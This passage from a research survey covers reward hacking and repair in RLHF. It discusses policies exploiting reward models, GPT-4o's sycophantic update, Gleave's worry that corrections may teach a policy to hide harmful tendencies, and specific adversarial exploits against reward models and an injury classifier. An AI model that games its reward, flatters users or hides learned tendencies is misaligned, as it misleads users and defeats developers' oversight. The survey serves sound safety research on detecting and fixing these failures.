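The pooled reward model's lead probably comes partly from having more data. By round four, it had 4,000 pairs and the others had 1,000, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that reward models needed in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But the reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 pairs, or on a sample of the same size, also did far better than the first round's model. They had the same amount of data as that model, so their improvement must have come from which outputs were labeled. Wolf and colleagues did not include a run with 4,000 pairs from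 the original policy, which would have shown how much of the gain from pooling required repeated rounds.

With the smaller reward models, combining the models was a poor substitute for pooling the data. This may be because averaging shrinks an error without removing it. If the first round's model gives an exploit an undeserved bonus of four points and three later models give it none, averaging their scores still leaves a bonus of one point. Taking the lowest score removes the bonus, but then a good answer can get a low reward if any one model underrates it. With the larger reward models, both methods improved a great deal and came close to pooling by the fourth round. They also require every earlier model to score every output, whereas pooling adds computation when the reward model is trained.

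For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and every combination still showed some overoptimization after four. Average scores showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the reward model's and gold model's scores, after putting them on the same scale. In each round, the distributions became more similar as the policy approached the outputs on which the reward model had trained, then diverged as it moved further, fastest in the first round. Each round therefore made the reward model reliable over a wider range of outputs, but continued training could still push the policy outside that range.

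More rounds of labeling and retraining might not fix the reward model. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem about models whose use changes the data they later receive. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it and then retraining it on the policy's outputs produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs.

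Policy training generally breaks this condition. In the exact solution to the training objective, a reward difference of 0.001 points matters as much at a τ of 0.0001 as a difference of one point does at a τ of 0.1. Real training stops well short of that solution, but small changes in the reward can still lead the policy to new outputs.

These simulations used small models and labels that were correct by definition. The comparisons between methods may carry over to larger systems better than the number of rounds before progress slowed.

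### Why an exploited policy may not recover

The starting policy mattered as much as any other choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the latest policy, using data sampled from all rounds, the policy was overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. When they sampled data the same way but restarted from the original policy, performance improved every round.

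They attribute the failure to a loss of variety after prolonged training. Policy training compares outputs that the policy produces. Suppose an exploit appears in 99.9% of them and the repaired reward model now scores it correctly. A batch of 256 outputs, the number used in these experiments, has only a 23% chance of including even one without the exploit. In the other batches, every output contains the exploit, so the correction does not favor any output over another.

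The new labels have the same problem. Both answers in each pair came from the latest policy, so if nearly all of its answers share an exploit, few pairs can reveal it. This is a good reason to keep older pairs in the mixture.

The KL penalty can also work against the repair. In the runs that blended old and new weights, it measured the policy's distance from that round's starting point. If the starting policy already contains an exploit, the KL term penalizes the policy for abandoning it. The penalty was too weak to matter much here, but a developer who uses a stronger one should keep measuring distance from a policy known to be free of exploits. Blending did lead to steady improvement on average, though it didn't fix the runs that had been badly overoptimized.

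In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, by contrast, policies that kept training did recover from temporary drops. Their training method may explain this. It stored past experience without the rewards and rescored it with the current reward model, so correcting the reward model also changed the rewards for old behavior. The human player's moves stayed in this store permanently, and the policy sometimes took random actions. A language model that learns only from its own latest outputs lacks these examples of other behavior. Nobody tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that a policy can recover more easily if good alternatives remain in its training data.

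Restarting from the original policy avoids the problem but discards the policy's earlier training. Wolf and colleagues trained for 24,000 steps over four rounds, and only the last 6,000 shaped the final policy. They add that restarting limits what a policy could gain from continued training.

### Rolling the policy back

The AI safety researcher Adam Gleave has proposed going back only as far as the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy. The developer trains the policy from the checkpoint, collects human judgments on the result, and retrains the reward model. The developer then discards the new policy and repeats the same stretch of training from the checkpoint with the corrected reward. This can be done once per checkpoint or repeated until people approve the result. The policy that the developer keeps should then not earn reward for the exploits that were rewarded in the discarded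 copies.

Gleave has a reason besides efficiency. If training ever rewards a harmful tendency, later corrections may remove it or train the policy to hide it better. He is unsure which would happen.

A policy that picks up an exploit during training may not recover, even if later labels correct the exploit. Some of the exploited policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiment never did, and nothing in the experiment involved hiding. This counts against the objection that the policy is the product and the reward model only a tool, so a temporary exploit does no harm beyond some wasted training. But their rounds were long, which gave the policies a great deal of time to collapse. Labels that arrive sooner might make rollback unnecessary.

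Gleave suspects that the method would need much more data than ordinary RLHF. He suggests measuring how much slower it is, as an estimate of the "robustness tax", meaning the extra resources needed to get a reward model that a policy can't exploit. As an invented example, suppose a run of 6,000 steps has ten checkpoints, and the stretch leading to each checkpoint takes two attempts on average. Policy training doubles to 12,000 steps, which is half of what four full restarts would require. But if people label 1,000 pairs after every attempt, they label 20,000 pairs, compared with 4,000 for the four restarts.

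People can also approve a policy that contains an exploit. If they look at 100 outputs and the exploit appears in 1% of them, they will miss it 37% of the time, and it will become part of the next checkpoint. Placing checkpoints closer together wastes less training when an attempt fails, but it also makes exploits harder to spot because they have less time to spread before people look.

### Changing the reward after a failure in a deployed model

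Some failures are discovered only after release. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so more ratings of the same kind could have made the model more sycophantic.

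The usual checks did not stop the release. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

The immediate fix involved no new labels. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) late on Sunday and began restoring the previous model on Monday. This was much like the rollback Gleave describes, except that the policy being rolled back had already reached the public. OpenAI also promised to refine its core training techniques in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

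OpenAI made the change to training with its next major model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy on conversations representative of real use and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI does not specify whether people or another model assigned the scores. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward signal may not account for the whole reduction.

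Human judgment played a larger and better-described part in a later update. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped improve the model's responses in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on AI. Among other tasks, they wrote ideal responses and rated the safety of the model's answers. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 further, and estimates that responses that fell short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common in these areas. In a separate comparison of more than 1,800 responses, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

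This comes close to labeling a deployed policy's failures and training on the labels, although OpenAI does not say whether it retrained a reward model or trained GPT-5 directly on the clinicians' answers. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of judgments, which limits how precisely any reward model could learn from their labels.

The goblin case shows how long the effects of a faulty reward can persist after developers notice them. OpenAI first clearly saw its models' tendency to mention goblins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, but found the cause only after GPT-5.4. It then removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered training data containing the creature words. The filtering was needed because developers reuse a model's outputs to train its successors, and many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data already mentioned goblins or gremlins.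 GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause, so it developed the same tendency. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress it.

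## Searching for failures before the policy exploits them

A developer can also look for a reward model's errors before any policy trains against it. If the developer finds and fixes an error at this stage, no policy is rewarded for exploiting it, so there is no need to reverse learned behavior or return to an earlier checkpoint. But failures can be too rare to find efficiently by random sampling. If a fairly reliable model misjudges 3 inputs in 100,000, people would have to label about 33,000 random inputs to find one failure. Researchers therefore search for inputs that meet some criterion, such as a high score from one reward model and a low score from another. The methods differ most in how they then decide which scores are wrong.

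### Labeling behavior that has not happened yet

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) developed a way to collect the labels on hypothetical outcomes that Leike and colleagues had wanted. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), starts with a model trained on recorded behavior to predict what each action leads to in the environment. A program uses this model to compose trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the developer retrains the reward model on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent acts on the learned reward in the real environment only after that.

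The program looks for the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J estimates how useful a label on the trajectory would be, and p is the probability that the environment model gives it. The constant λ sets how realistic the trajectory must be. If λ is zero, the trajectory can include states that would never occur or that a person could not interpret. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J and tested what happened when they left each one out:

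| What J measures | Purpose | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several reward models | Find labels likely to change the predictions | Worse results in digit recognition and navigation |
| Predicted reward | Find behavior that the model overrates | No loss in navigation |
| The negative of predicted reward | Add examples of unsafe behavior | The largest loss in car racing, none in navigation |
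| Distance from trajectories already labeled | Cover more kinds of behavior | Worse digit recognition at first, better later; no loss in navigation |

In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the final test. A rival method collected labels on the behavior of a policy that was optimizing the current reward, much as Christiano and colleagues had. That policy never came near the trap in training, so its reward model learned nothing about the trap, and the agent failed 75% of the time in the test. With ReQueST, the reward model recognized every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap.

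In the same task, the first labeled trajectories moved up and to the right until they reached the goal. The reward model extrapolated from these and also predicted high reward for continuing up and to the right past the goal. The search for trajectories with the highest predicted reward therefore found ones that ended in the upper right corner, and labels marking that corner as neutral removed the error before any agent could exploit it. Removing only the search for high predicted reward did no harm, probably because the search for novel trajectories also reached the corners.

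These results have two large qualifications. All the labels came from a program that knew the true reward, and the researchers deliberately designed the navigation test so that labels from outside the training environment would help. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the rival methods and sometimes did worse. In car racing it did better even when training and test conditions matched, mainly because the rivals' driving rarely produced unsafe states to label. Synthesized behavior therefore seems most useful for situations that a policy seldom reaches in training but could reach later.

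Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated labeler with people. Their agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors first explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, and the researchers used the recordings to train a model to generate video of what an agent would see. The reward labels took another ten hours of work, in which a contractor watched short generated clips and drew a curve for each one showing how much reward every moment deserved. The first 500 clips showed random actions. The researchers trained a reward model on these labeled clips, then generated 100 clips to maximize its predicted reward and 100 to minimize it, and collected curves for those too.

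The resulting agent collected two apples on average. An ordinary agent that learned from the true reward collected all three, but fell more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors who were exploring. These results are good evidence that people can judge generated video of a simple scene, which Leike and colleagues had doubted. They are weaker evidence that searching by predicted reward helps, because the researchers varied the total number of clips without separating random clips from optimized ones, and performance leveled off at about 250 clips.

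In a second version of the arena, the distance between two blocks set the ordinary agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and collected almost no apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. Its reward model had learned from the contractor's curves to give low scores near the blocks. The setup gave ReQueST an advantage, since moving the blocks did not affect the learned reward its agent was pursuing. Rahtz and colleagues note that their method requires people to recognize unsafe states, and that future systems might tamper in ways nobody can recognize.

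### Paying people to fool a classifier

People can write text inputs themselves, without a simulated world. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, comes closest to a full test of proactive repair with human labels throughout. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected sentences that seemed to describe a character being injured. The classifier filtered sentences rather than training a policy, but its worst errors, like a reward model's, were bad outputs that received good scores.

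The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labeled snippets, each containing three sentences of a story and a continuation. They then ran three rounds of attack, looking for snippets that described an injury but that the classifier scored as less than 5% likely to do so. After each round, they trained a new classifier on the old and new data.

| Round | Source of new snippets | New training labels | Share labeled injurious |
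|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People wrote them unaided | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | A language model paraphrased snippets from round 1 | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | People rewrote snippets with software that suggested changes | 4,904 | 62% |

The researchers removed one original snippet for each new one they added, so any improvement had to come from better data rather than more data. By the end, the new snippets made up about 11% of the total.

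Contractors using the software took 13 minutes on average to find a failure of the first classifier, at a cost of about $8 each. The team estimated that finding one by labeling random snippets would have cost about $10,000.

Over the three rounds, the time needed to find a failure without the software rose from 20 minutes to 44. With the software, it took 26 minutes after the final round. Each later classifier also resisted more of the attacks aimed at earlier ones. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so the repairs had introduced few new failures, and most of the remaining ones were old but undiscovered.

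The repairs made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The first and last classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets, using a very strict threshold that also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. A strict threshold can't make a reward model reliable, because the model has to rank the acceptable outputs as well as reject the bad ones.

The team later decided that its first public account had been too positive. The team had hoped for a classifier that never failed as far as anyone could tell, and the result fell well short. One researcher used the rewriting software to produce, in about 40 minutes, a snippet in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned a 0.10% probability to an injury.

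A follow-up test suggested that the classifier had barely learned the new examples. With a cutoff of 50% instead of the strict threshold, it judged more than 99% of the held-out snippets from the third round to be harmless. The team blamed the small size of its models. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried showing the new examples to the classifier three to five times as often, which had almost no effect. Repeating examples may do little if the model isn't capable enough to learn what they have in common.

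The team also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize features peculiar to the team's own attacks. Contractors had repeated simple tricks, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the third round's snippets. More frequent updates would have made those tricks stop working and pushed contractors to find others. The instructions were also flawed, because they required contractors to lower the score while keeping the snippet injurious. Contractors therefore tended to write borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team did not consider the project a proper negative result, because different choices might have worked. That seems fair, but the experiment shows that almost 19,000 human labels on deliberately difficult inputs can leave blatant failures in place.

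### Training a policy to attack the reward model

Hiring people to write attacks is slow, and Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated both the writing and the labeling. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate language model to write responses that fool a target reward model. It uses a second reward model for comparison. Writing R₁ for the target's score and R₂ for the second model's score, the attacking policy receives

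R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

for a response y to prompt x, as long as R₁ is higher than the target's average score for ordinary responses to that prompt. Otherwise it receives less. The constant λ is usually greater than one, so the attacking policy does best with responses that the target rates above average and the second model rates very low.

Bukharin and colleagues compared the size of the disagreement with the scores of a gold reward model. The correlation was only −0.05 among ordinary responses, but −0.70 among responses from the attacking policy, where disagreement was much larger. Strong disagreement can therefore identify bad responses, even though weaker disagreement is mostly noise and had been an unreliable way to choose pairs in 2017.

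The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human judges compared its responses with ordinary ones and confirmed that it had succeeded in 100% of cases against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the Llama model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the Nemotron-4 model to responses without punctuation. Policies trained too long against the same reward models produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time. In a separate simulation, such policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, like too much formatting.

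To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues keep only the attacks with unusually strong disagreement. They pair each one with an ordinary response to the same prompt, chosen from those that score above average, and label the ordinary response as better. No person checks the label. In each round, they add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeded.

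Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, rising from 83.29% to 83.99%. But policies trained against the repaired models stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary reward models, as measured by other language models and a separate reward model. In simulations with a gold model, the policies' peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality held up for longer. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. Using more than about 1,000 attacks made the policies worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety among the attacks.

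Pairs with gibberish or missing punctuation helped even with ordinary policies, which is a little surprising because those policies seldom write that way. A possible explanation is that a typical response beats an unusual one in every added pair, so the reward model may learn to give unusual responses lower scores in general. This would work somewhat like a KL penalty and have a similar drawback, since an unusual response can be excellent, as AlphaGo's move 37 was. Bukharin and colleagues did not test for this side effect.

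### Steering text toward misjudged responses

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the reward model's own scores to search for its errors. One language model, trained on human preferences, writes responses that should be good, while the search favors wording that the reward model scores low. A second language model, trained on the same preferences with the labels reversed, writes responses that should be bad, while the search favors wording that the reward model scores high. Both searches also require the text to remain fluent. REFORM labels each response good or bad according to which language model wrote it.

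The researchers generated new responses for only 5% of the training pairs. They chose the pairs that the reward model predicted most confidently, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence the model most. They kept a new response only if the reward model ranked it wrongly against a response from the original data, and then trained a new reward model on the old and new pairs together.

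Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two public datasets about helpful and harmless answers. Another language model altered the test responses by padding them with extra words, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the repaired model's accuracy less than the original's, though the repaired model did slightly worse with capitalization. In the version published in 2026, which covers reward models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, they report a 35% to 45% average improvement in robustness. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the repaired model made about three more mistakes on the first and nine more on the second, which could easily be chance.

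Pathmanathan and Huang also used the repaired model to improve policies in three ways: best-of-16 sampling, reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning directly on pairs the reward model had ranked. In each case, a language model judged the resulting answers to be slightly less harmful than those obtained with the original reward model, and they were about equally readable. Of two measures of the answers' variety, one rose slightly after reinforcement learning, and both fell slightly after direct fine-tuning. These tests show that the repair did not make the reward model worse for ordinary use, but they leave open whether it delays overoptimization, because the researchers stopped reinforcement learning early and did not report how quality changed during training.

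In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues look for prompts on which the policy gives an unsafe answer and the reward model fails to penalize it, then repair both. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a language model to propose and refine written descriptions of possible biases. It found, for example, that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favors answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. People can check descriptions like these more easily than thousands of separate examples. Developers can also use them to choose which close contrasts to collect, such as a good answer with redundant spacing against a worse one without it.

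### Labels inferred from how an example was made

Adv-RM and REFORM infer each label from how the example was made. This takes almost no work, but the label is wrong whenever the generating process doesn't do what the researchers intended. An attacking policy may write a good response by accident, and a language model trained to give harmful answers may give a harmless one.

Keeping only the examples that the reward model seems to misjudge makes this problem worse. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 responses that are meant to be bad, but 50 are actually good, and the reward model scores 90% of both kinds correctly. It gives a high score to 95 of the 950 bad responses, which are real failures, and to 45 of the 50 good ones. The developer keeps all 140 and labels them bad, so about a third of the labels are wrong.

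After a successful repair, the reward model might score 99% of both kinds correctly. The same search would then yield about 10 real failures and 50 good responses, so more than four-fifths of the labels would be wrong. As the reward model improves, wrong labels make up a larger share of the search results. This may be another reason extra rounds and extra data stop helping, although nobody has measured the effect in Adv-RM or REFORM.

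The data from Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the problem can be serious. In the first round, people were supposed to submit a snippet only if they believed it contained an injury, yet labelers found an injury in fewer than half of the training snippets. In the second round, the researchers instructed a language model to preserve any injury when it paraphrased, and kept only paraphrases that the classifier rated harmless. Labelers marked only 21% of those in the training data as injurious. If the researchers had inferred the labels, most of the new labels from these two rounds would have been wrong. Some of the snippets were borderline, as labelers disagreed on 10.2% of adversarial test snippets compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones.

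They also tried an automated attack that resembles Adv-RM, in which they rewarded a language model for writing snippets on which two classifiers gave very different answers. Often the snippet was harmless and one classifier had flagged it by mistake, so disagreement alone did not show which classifier was wrong. Adv-RM reduces this ambiguity by requiring the second reward model to give a very low score, and human judgments suggest that most of its labels were right. But the judges checked only 50 pairs for each reward model, and many of the attacks were so obviously bad that almost any ordinary response would have been better.

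Inferred labels are least reliable for subtle failures. In the earlier loan example, an attack might be a fluent answer with a wrong monthly payment. An ordinary answer from the same language model could easily contain a wrong figure too, and labeling it as better would teach the reward model nothing about arithmetic. Replacing human judges with another language model is also risky. Human judges confirmed 83% of Adv-RM's attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool the language-model judges as well.

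People could check these labels at a reasonable cost. Adv-RM adds only about 1,000 pairs per round, while developers already collect tens of thousands of comparisons. Pathmanathan and Huang say they relied on automatic labels for REFORM's examples because of the cost, but note that people could annotate those examples too. Checking a small sample is cheaper, but even if people confirm all of 50 randomly chosen labels, as many as 6% of the rest could still be wrong.

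### When the attack stops working

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer succeeded. The reward model may still have failures that a different kind of search, or the same search with more computing, could find.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can miss a failure if all their reward models make the same mistake. Suppose λ is 2 and both reward models give a bad response a score of 6. The attacking policy receives 6 − 2 × 6 = −6. If another bad response gets 4 from the target and 0 from the second model, the policy receives 4. The search therefore favors the second response, although the target overrates the first one more. If a developer retrains both models on the same new pairs, the models may also become more alike, and the attack could stop working partly because they agree on their errors.

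A reward model can also learn to detect features specific to the attacks it trains on. If all of those attacks lack punctuation, it can resist them by penalizing missing punctuation, without learning anything else about quality. The Redwood team suspected something similar in its own classifier. The evidence is clearer in Go, where new adversaries have beaten programs that had already trained against earlier ones.

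Even a perfect defense against the attack would not prevent every exploit, because the attack and an ordinary policy search for different things. The attacks on the three leading reward models were mostly unlike what overtrained policies wrote. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, it mattered how often the starting policy triggered each error. A search that ignores this frequency may use labels on failures that no policy would reach. ReQueST and REFORM include a term that favors realistic trajectories or fluent text, which probably helps, but a particular policy won't necessarily produce those realistic inputs.

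A stronger test attacks the repaired model with a method that was not used in the repair. The longer policy runs in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments are therefore better evidence than the failure of their attack, because ordinary policy training is a different kind of search. REFORM's four alterations were also not produced by its own search, but they covered only a few surface changes. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that their method protects against every kind of change, and they say that generating all possible failures could be intractable.

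Measuring how much effort it takes to find a new failure is also more informative than reporting only whether an attack succeeded. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, about 19,000 labels doubled the time needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26. Raising that time from 13 minutes to 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, would take roughly 13 doublings. If each doubling took as many labels as the first, that would require about 250,000 labels. The true number could be lower with larger models and more frequent retraining, or much higher if the first doubling was the easiest.

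## When there are too many failures to label

Repair can fail even when every label is correct. There may be more failures than people have time to label, or the reward model may be unable to learn the correction from the labels. Both problems depend on how far the reward model generalizes from each label.

### Counting the labels

Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features capture everything that matters about an answer, such as whether it is correct, whether it contains a list and whether it flatters the user. These features can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. If the reward model can't generalize from a label on one combination to any other, people have to label all of them. At one minute per label, that is almost nine years of full-time work for one person. But if each feature adds or subtracts a fixed number of points wherever it appears, the reward model has only 20 numbers to learn, and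 the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Even at ten labels per feature, one person could label all 200 answers in an afternoon.

Real cases often fall in between, because the value of one feature can depend on another. For example, a list may make a recipe better but a letter of condolence worse.

| How features affect the score | Numbers to learn with 20 features | With 40 features |
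|---|---|---|
| Each feature has a fixed value | 20 | 40 |
| Pairs of features also matter | 210 | 820 |
| Groups of three also matter | 1,350 | 10,700 |
| Every combination has its own value | 1,048,576 | About 1.1 trillion |

The table is optimistic in one respect, since it assumes that the reward model is given the features, which a real one also has to learn.

A reward model that is too simple can't learn some corrections. Suppose that saying "I double-checked" is good if the assistant did check and bad if it didn't. A reward model that gives this assurance a single fixed value b can't represent both cases. The value b must be positive to fit pairs in which the assistant checked and negative to fit pairs in which it didn't, so more labels only push b back and forth. The model needs a separate term for the combination of an assurance and a real check, and a record that shows whether the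 check took place.

A large network can represent such combinations but may not learn them from the available examples. Ziegler and colleagues' classifier, for instance, seems to have learned very little from its new snippets.

### Retraining on 15,000 pairs of known exploits

Baldo and colleagues tested whether a large batch of corrections could fix a reward model for clinical counseling. The original model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The researchers monitored a policy as it trained against this model for 200 steps and found 20 flaws that the model seemed to reward, including asking several questions at once, explaining the science behind an exercise when the patient hadn't asked, and opening with filler such as "Okay, so".

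The researchers then built new preference pairs from replies that the policy had written during training. The preferred reply in each pair had to show none of the 20 flaws, according to a language model, and score above the 75th percentile on the original reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt and showed at least one flaw. This produced about 15,000 pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so before training a new reward model.

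The reward model's accuracy on test pairs barely changed. A policy trained against it again improved at first on MindEval and then declined, while the reward model's score kept rising. MindEval is a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the counselor from 1 to 6.

No psychologist compared the replies in the new pairs, so this was not a test of human labels. The researchers' method of choosing preferred replies could even have strengthened flaws that were not on their list. Suppose the original reward model overrates praise for a patient's insight, so that praise appears in 30% of the top quarter of replies but only 10% of all replies. If the preferred replies come from the top quarter and the rejected ones are typical, 27% of the new pairs have praise only in the preferred reply and 7% only in the rejected one. A reward model with praise as its only input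 would learn a bonus of log(27/7), or 1.35 points, from these pairs. Monitoring after the retraining showed that the policy kept calling patients' observations "really useful", but there is no evidence that the flaw arose this way.

Psychologists could have avoided this problem by choosing the better reply themselves. They could also have chosen a perceptive reply with one small flaw over a bland one with none. But they might not have corrected every flaw on the list. Baldo and colleagues point out that starting a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies start that way. Someone who compares two replies at a time has no reason to object to it.

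With the new reward model, the monitoring found 15 flaws, which the researchers describe as mostly different from the original 20. One was ending a conversation with a curt "Night." or "Talk soon." This looks like overcorrection, because most of the original descriptions were about padding or added length. If the rejected replies were usually the longer ones, the new reward model may have learned to prefer short replies too strongly.

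The two lists overlap more than "mostly different" suggests. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both, and at least five other new entries closely match old ones, including restating the patient's words before asking a question. When a flaw returns, it suggests that the new pairs didn't teach the correction. New flaws suggest that the reward model had other errors or gained some in retraining. The paper doesn't report how common each flaw was before and after, so it is hard to tell which problem mattered more.

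Retraining also may not explain all of the difference between the lists. When the researchers kept the original reward model but trained the policy on longer conversations, the monitoring found 13 flaws, only some of which matched the original list.

Automatic labels don't always fail this badly. Bukharin and colleagues also let a reward model help choose the preferred responses, and their two rounds let policies train longer before getting worse. The counseling experiment is good evidence that a developer can't rely on a large set of automatically labeled exploits to make a reward model safe for long training, but it is much weaker evidence about what 15,000 careful human comparisons would do.

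### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues prefer to leave the reward model alone and correct the reward while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, turns each flaw that the monitoring finds into a written penalty. The reward for an output y to a prompt x becomes

r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of current penalties that apply to y)

The large language model that periodically reads the policy's outputs may propose a penalty if it finds the same flaw in replies to at least two prompts. A smaller language model checks every output against the current list of penalties. A penalty is dropped once none of the outputs checked in a training step trigger it.

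| | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, best score (1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counseling, final score | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, best score (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Creative writing, final score | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline but did not eliminate it. In counseling, more than 90% of the final replies from the policy trained without penalties had at least one of the 20 flaws, with an average of over four per reply. With penalties, the average was under two. The most common flaws persisted at low rates, possibly because the penalty is fixed at half a point, so a flaw that raises the reward model's score by more than that still increases the total reward.

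Language models rated the outputs on both tasks, and the judge was the same model that wrote the penalties. Two other language models rated the same counseling conversations and found similar or larger improvements, so the judge's bias toward its own rules is less likely to be the whole explanation. By the end of training, the policy with penalties was 1.14 points ahead on natural, unformulaic communication, but only 0.19 to 0.35 points ahead on the other four criteria, such as clinical accuracy. The method therefore seems best at removing the habits that its penalties describe.

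A written penalty corrects a single feature. It applies to every prompt immediately and doesn't depend on the reward model generalizing from examples. A person could also review 20 descriptions far more easily than 15,000 pairs, although nobody did so here. The penalties helped with the retrained reward model too, so a developer could use both methods.

The main weakness is that the monitoring is unlikely to detect a flaw unless it is fairly common. If a flaw appears in 1% of outputs, independently of the prompt, then monitoring two replies to each of 16 prompts would find it in replies to at least two prompts only about 4% of the time. For a flaw in 10% of outputs, the chance is about 84%. A rare but serious failure, such as dangerous medical advice, could therefore go undetected for a long time.

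### How much data robustness can require

A reward model may need many more labels to withstand a search for its errors than to do well on ordinary inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for a simple problem in which a classifier assigns points to one of two groups. Each point has d coordinates, and each coordinate gives a little information about the group. The coordinates also contain normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is proportional to d^(1/4). An attacker can then shift every coordinate by up to ε.

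A single labeled example is enough to classify 99% of ordinary points correctly, however large d is. To do equally well under attack, the number of examples has to grow roughly as

ε²√d

give or take a logarithmic factor, once ε is above a small threshold. No learning algorithm can do much better. If d rises from 10,000 to 1 million, the robust classifier needs about ten times as many examples, while the ordinary one still needs only one.

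A classifier trained on one example gives each coordinate a weight that is mostly noise. On ordinary points, these errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up the coordinates. But an attacker can shift each coordinate in whichever direction does the most harm, so the errors add up. More examples make the weights less noisy, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

The proof assumes normally distributed noise, an attacker who makes small changes to every coordinate, and examples drawn at random. Reward models for text don't fit these assumptions, and a repair round uses inputs chosen to expose errors, so the theorem can't be used to predict how many labels such a model needs. It does show that robustness can require far more labels than high accuracy on ordinary inputs, even in a simple problem where every label is correct. The number of extra labels grows only with the square root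 of d, much more slowly than the doubling with each feature in the worst case above.

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a problem in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to withstand an attack. But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate back to +1 or −1, the attack's small shifts disappear. It then no longer needs the extra examples, so a better-designed model can sometimes replace many labels.

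### Why a small average error can still be dangerous

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) examines what a reward model's average error implies about the policy. It measures error as the average difference between the learned and true rewards on the data, divided by the true reward's range. It measures the policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

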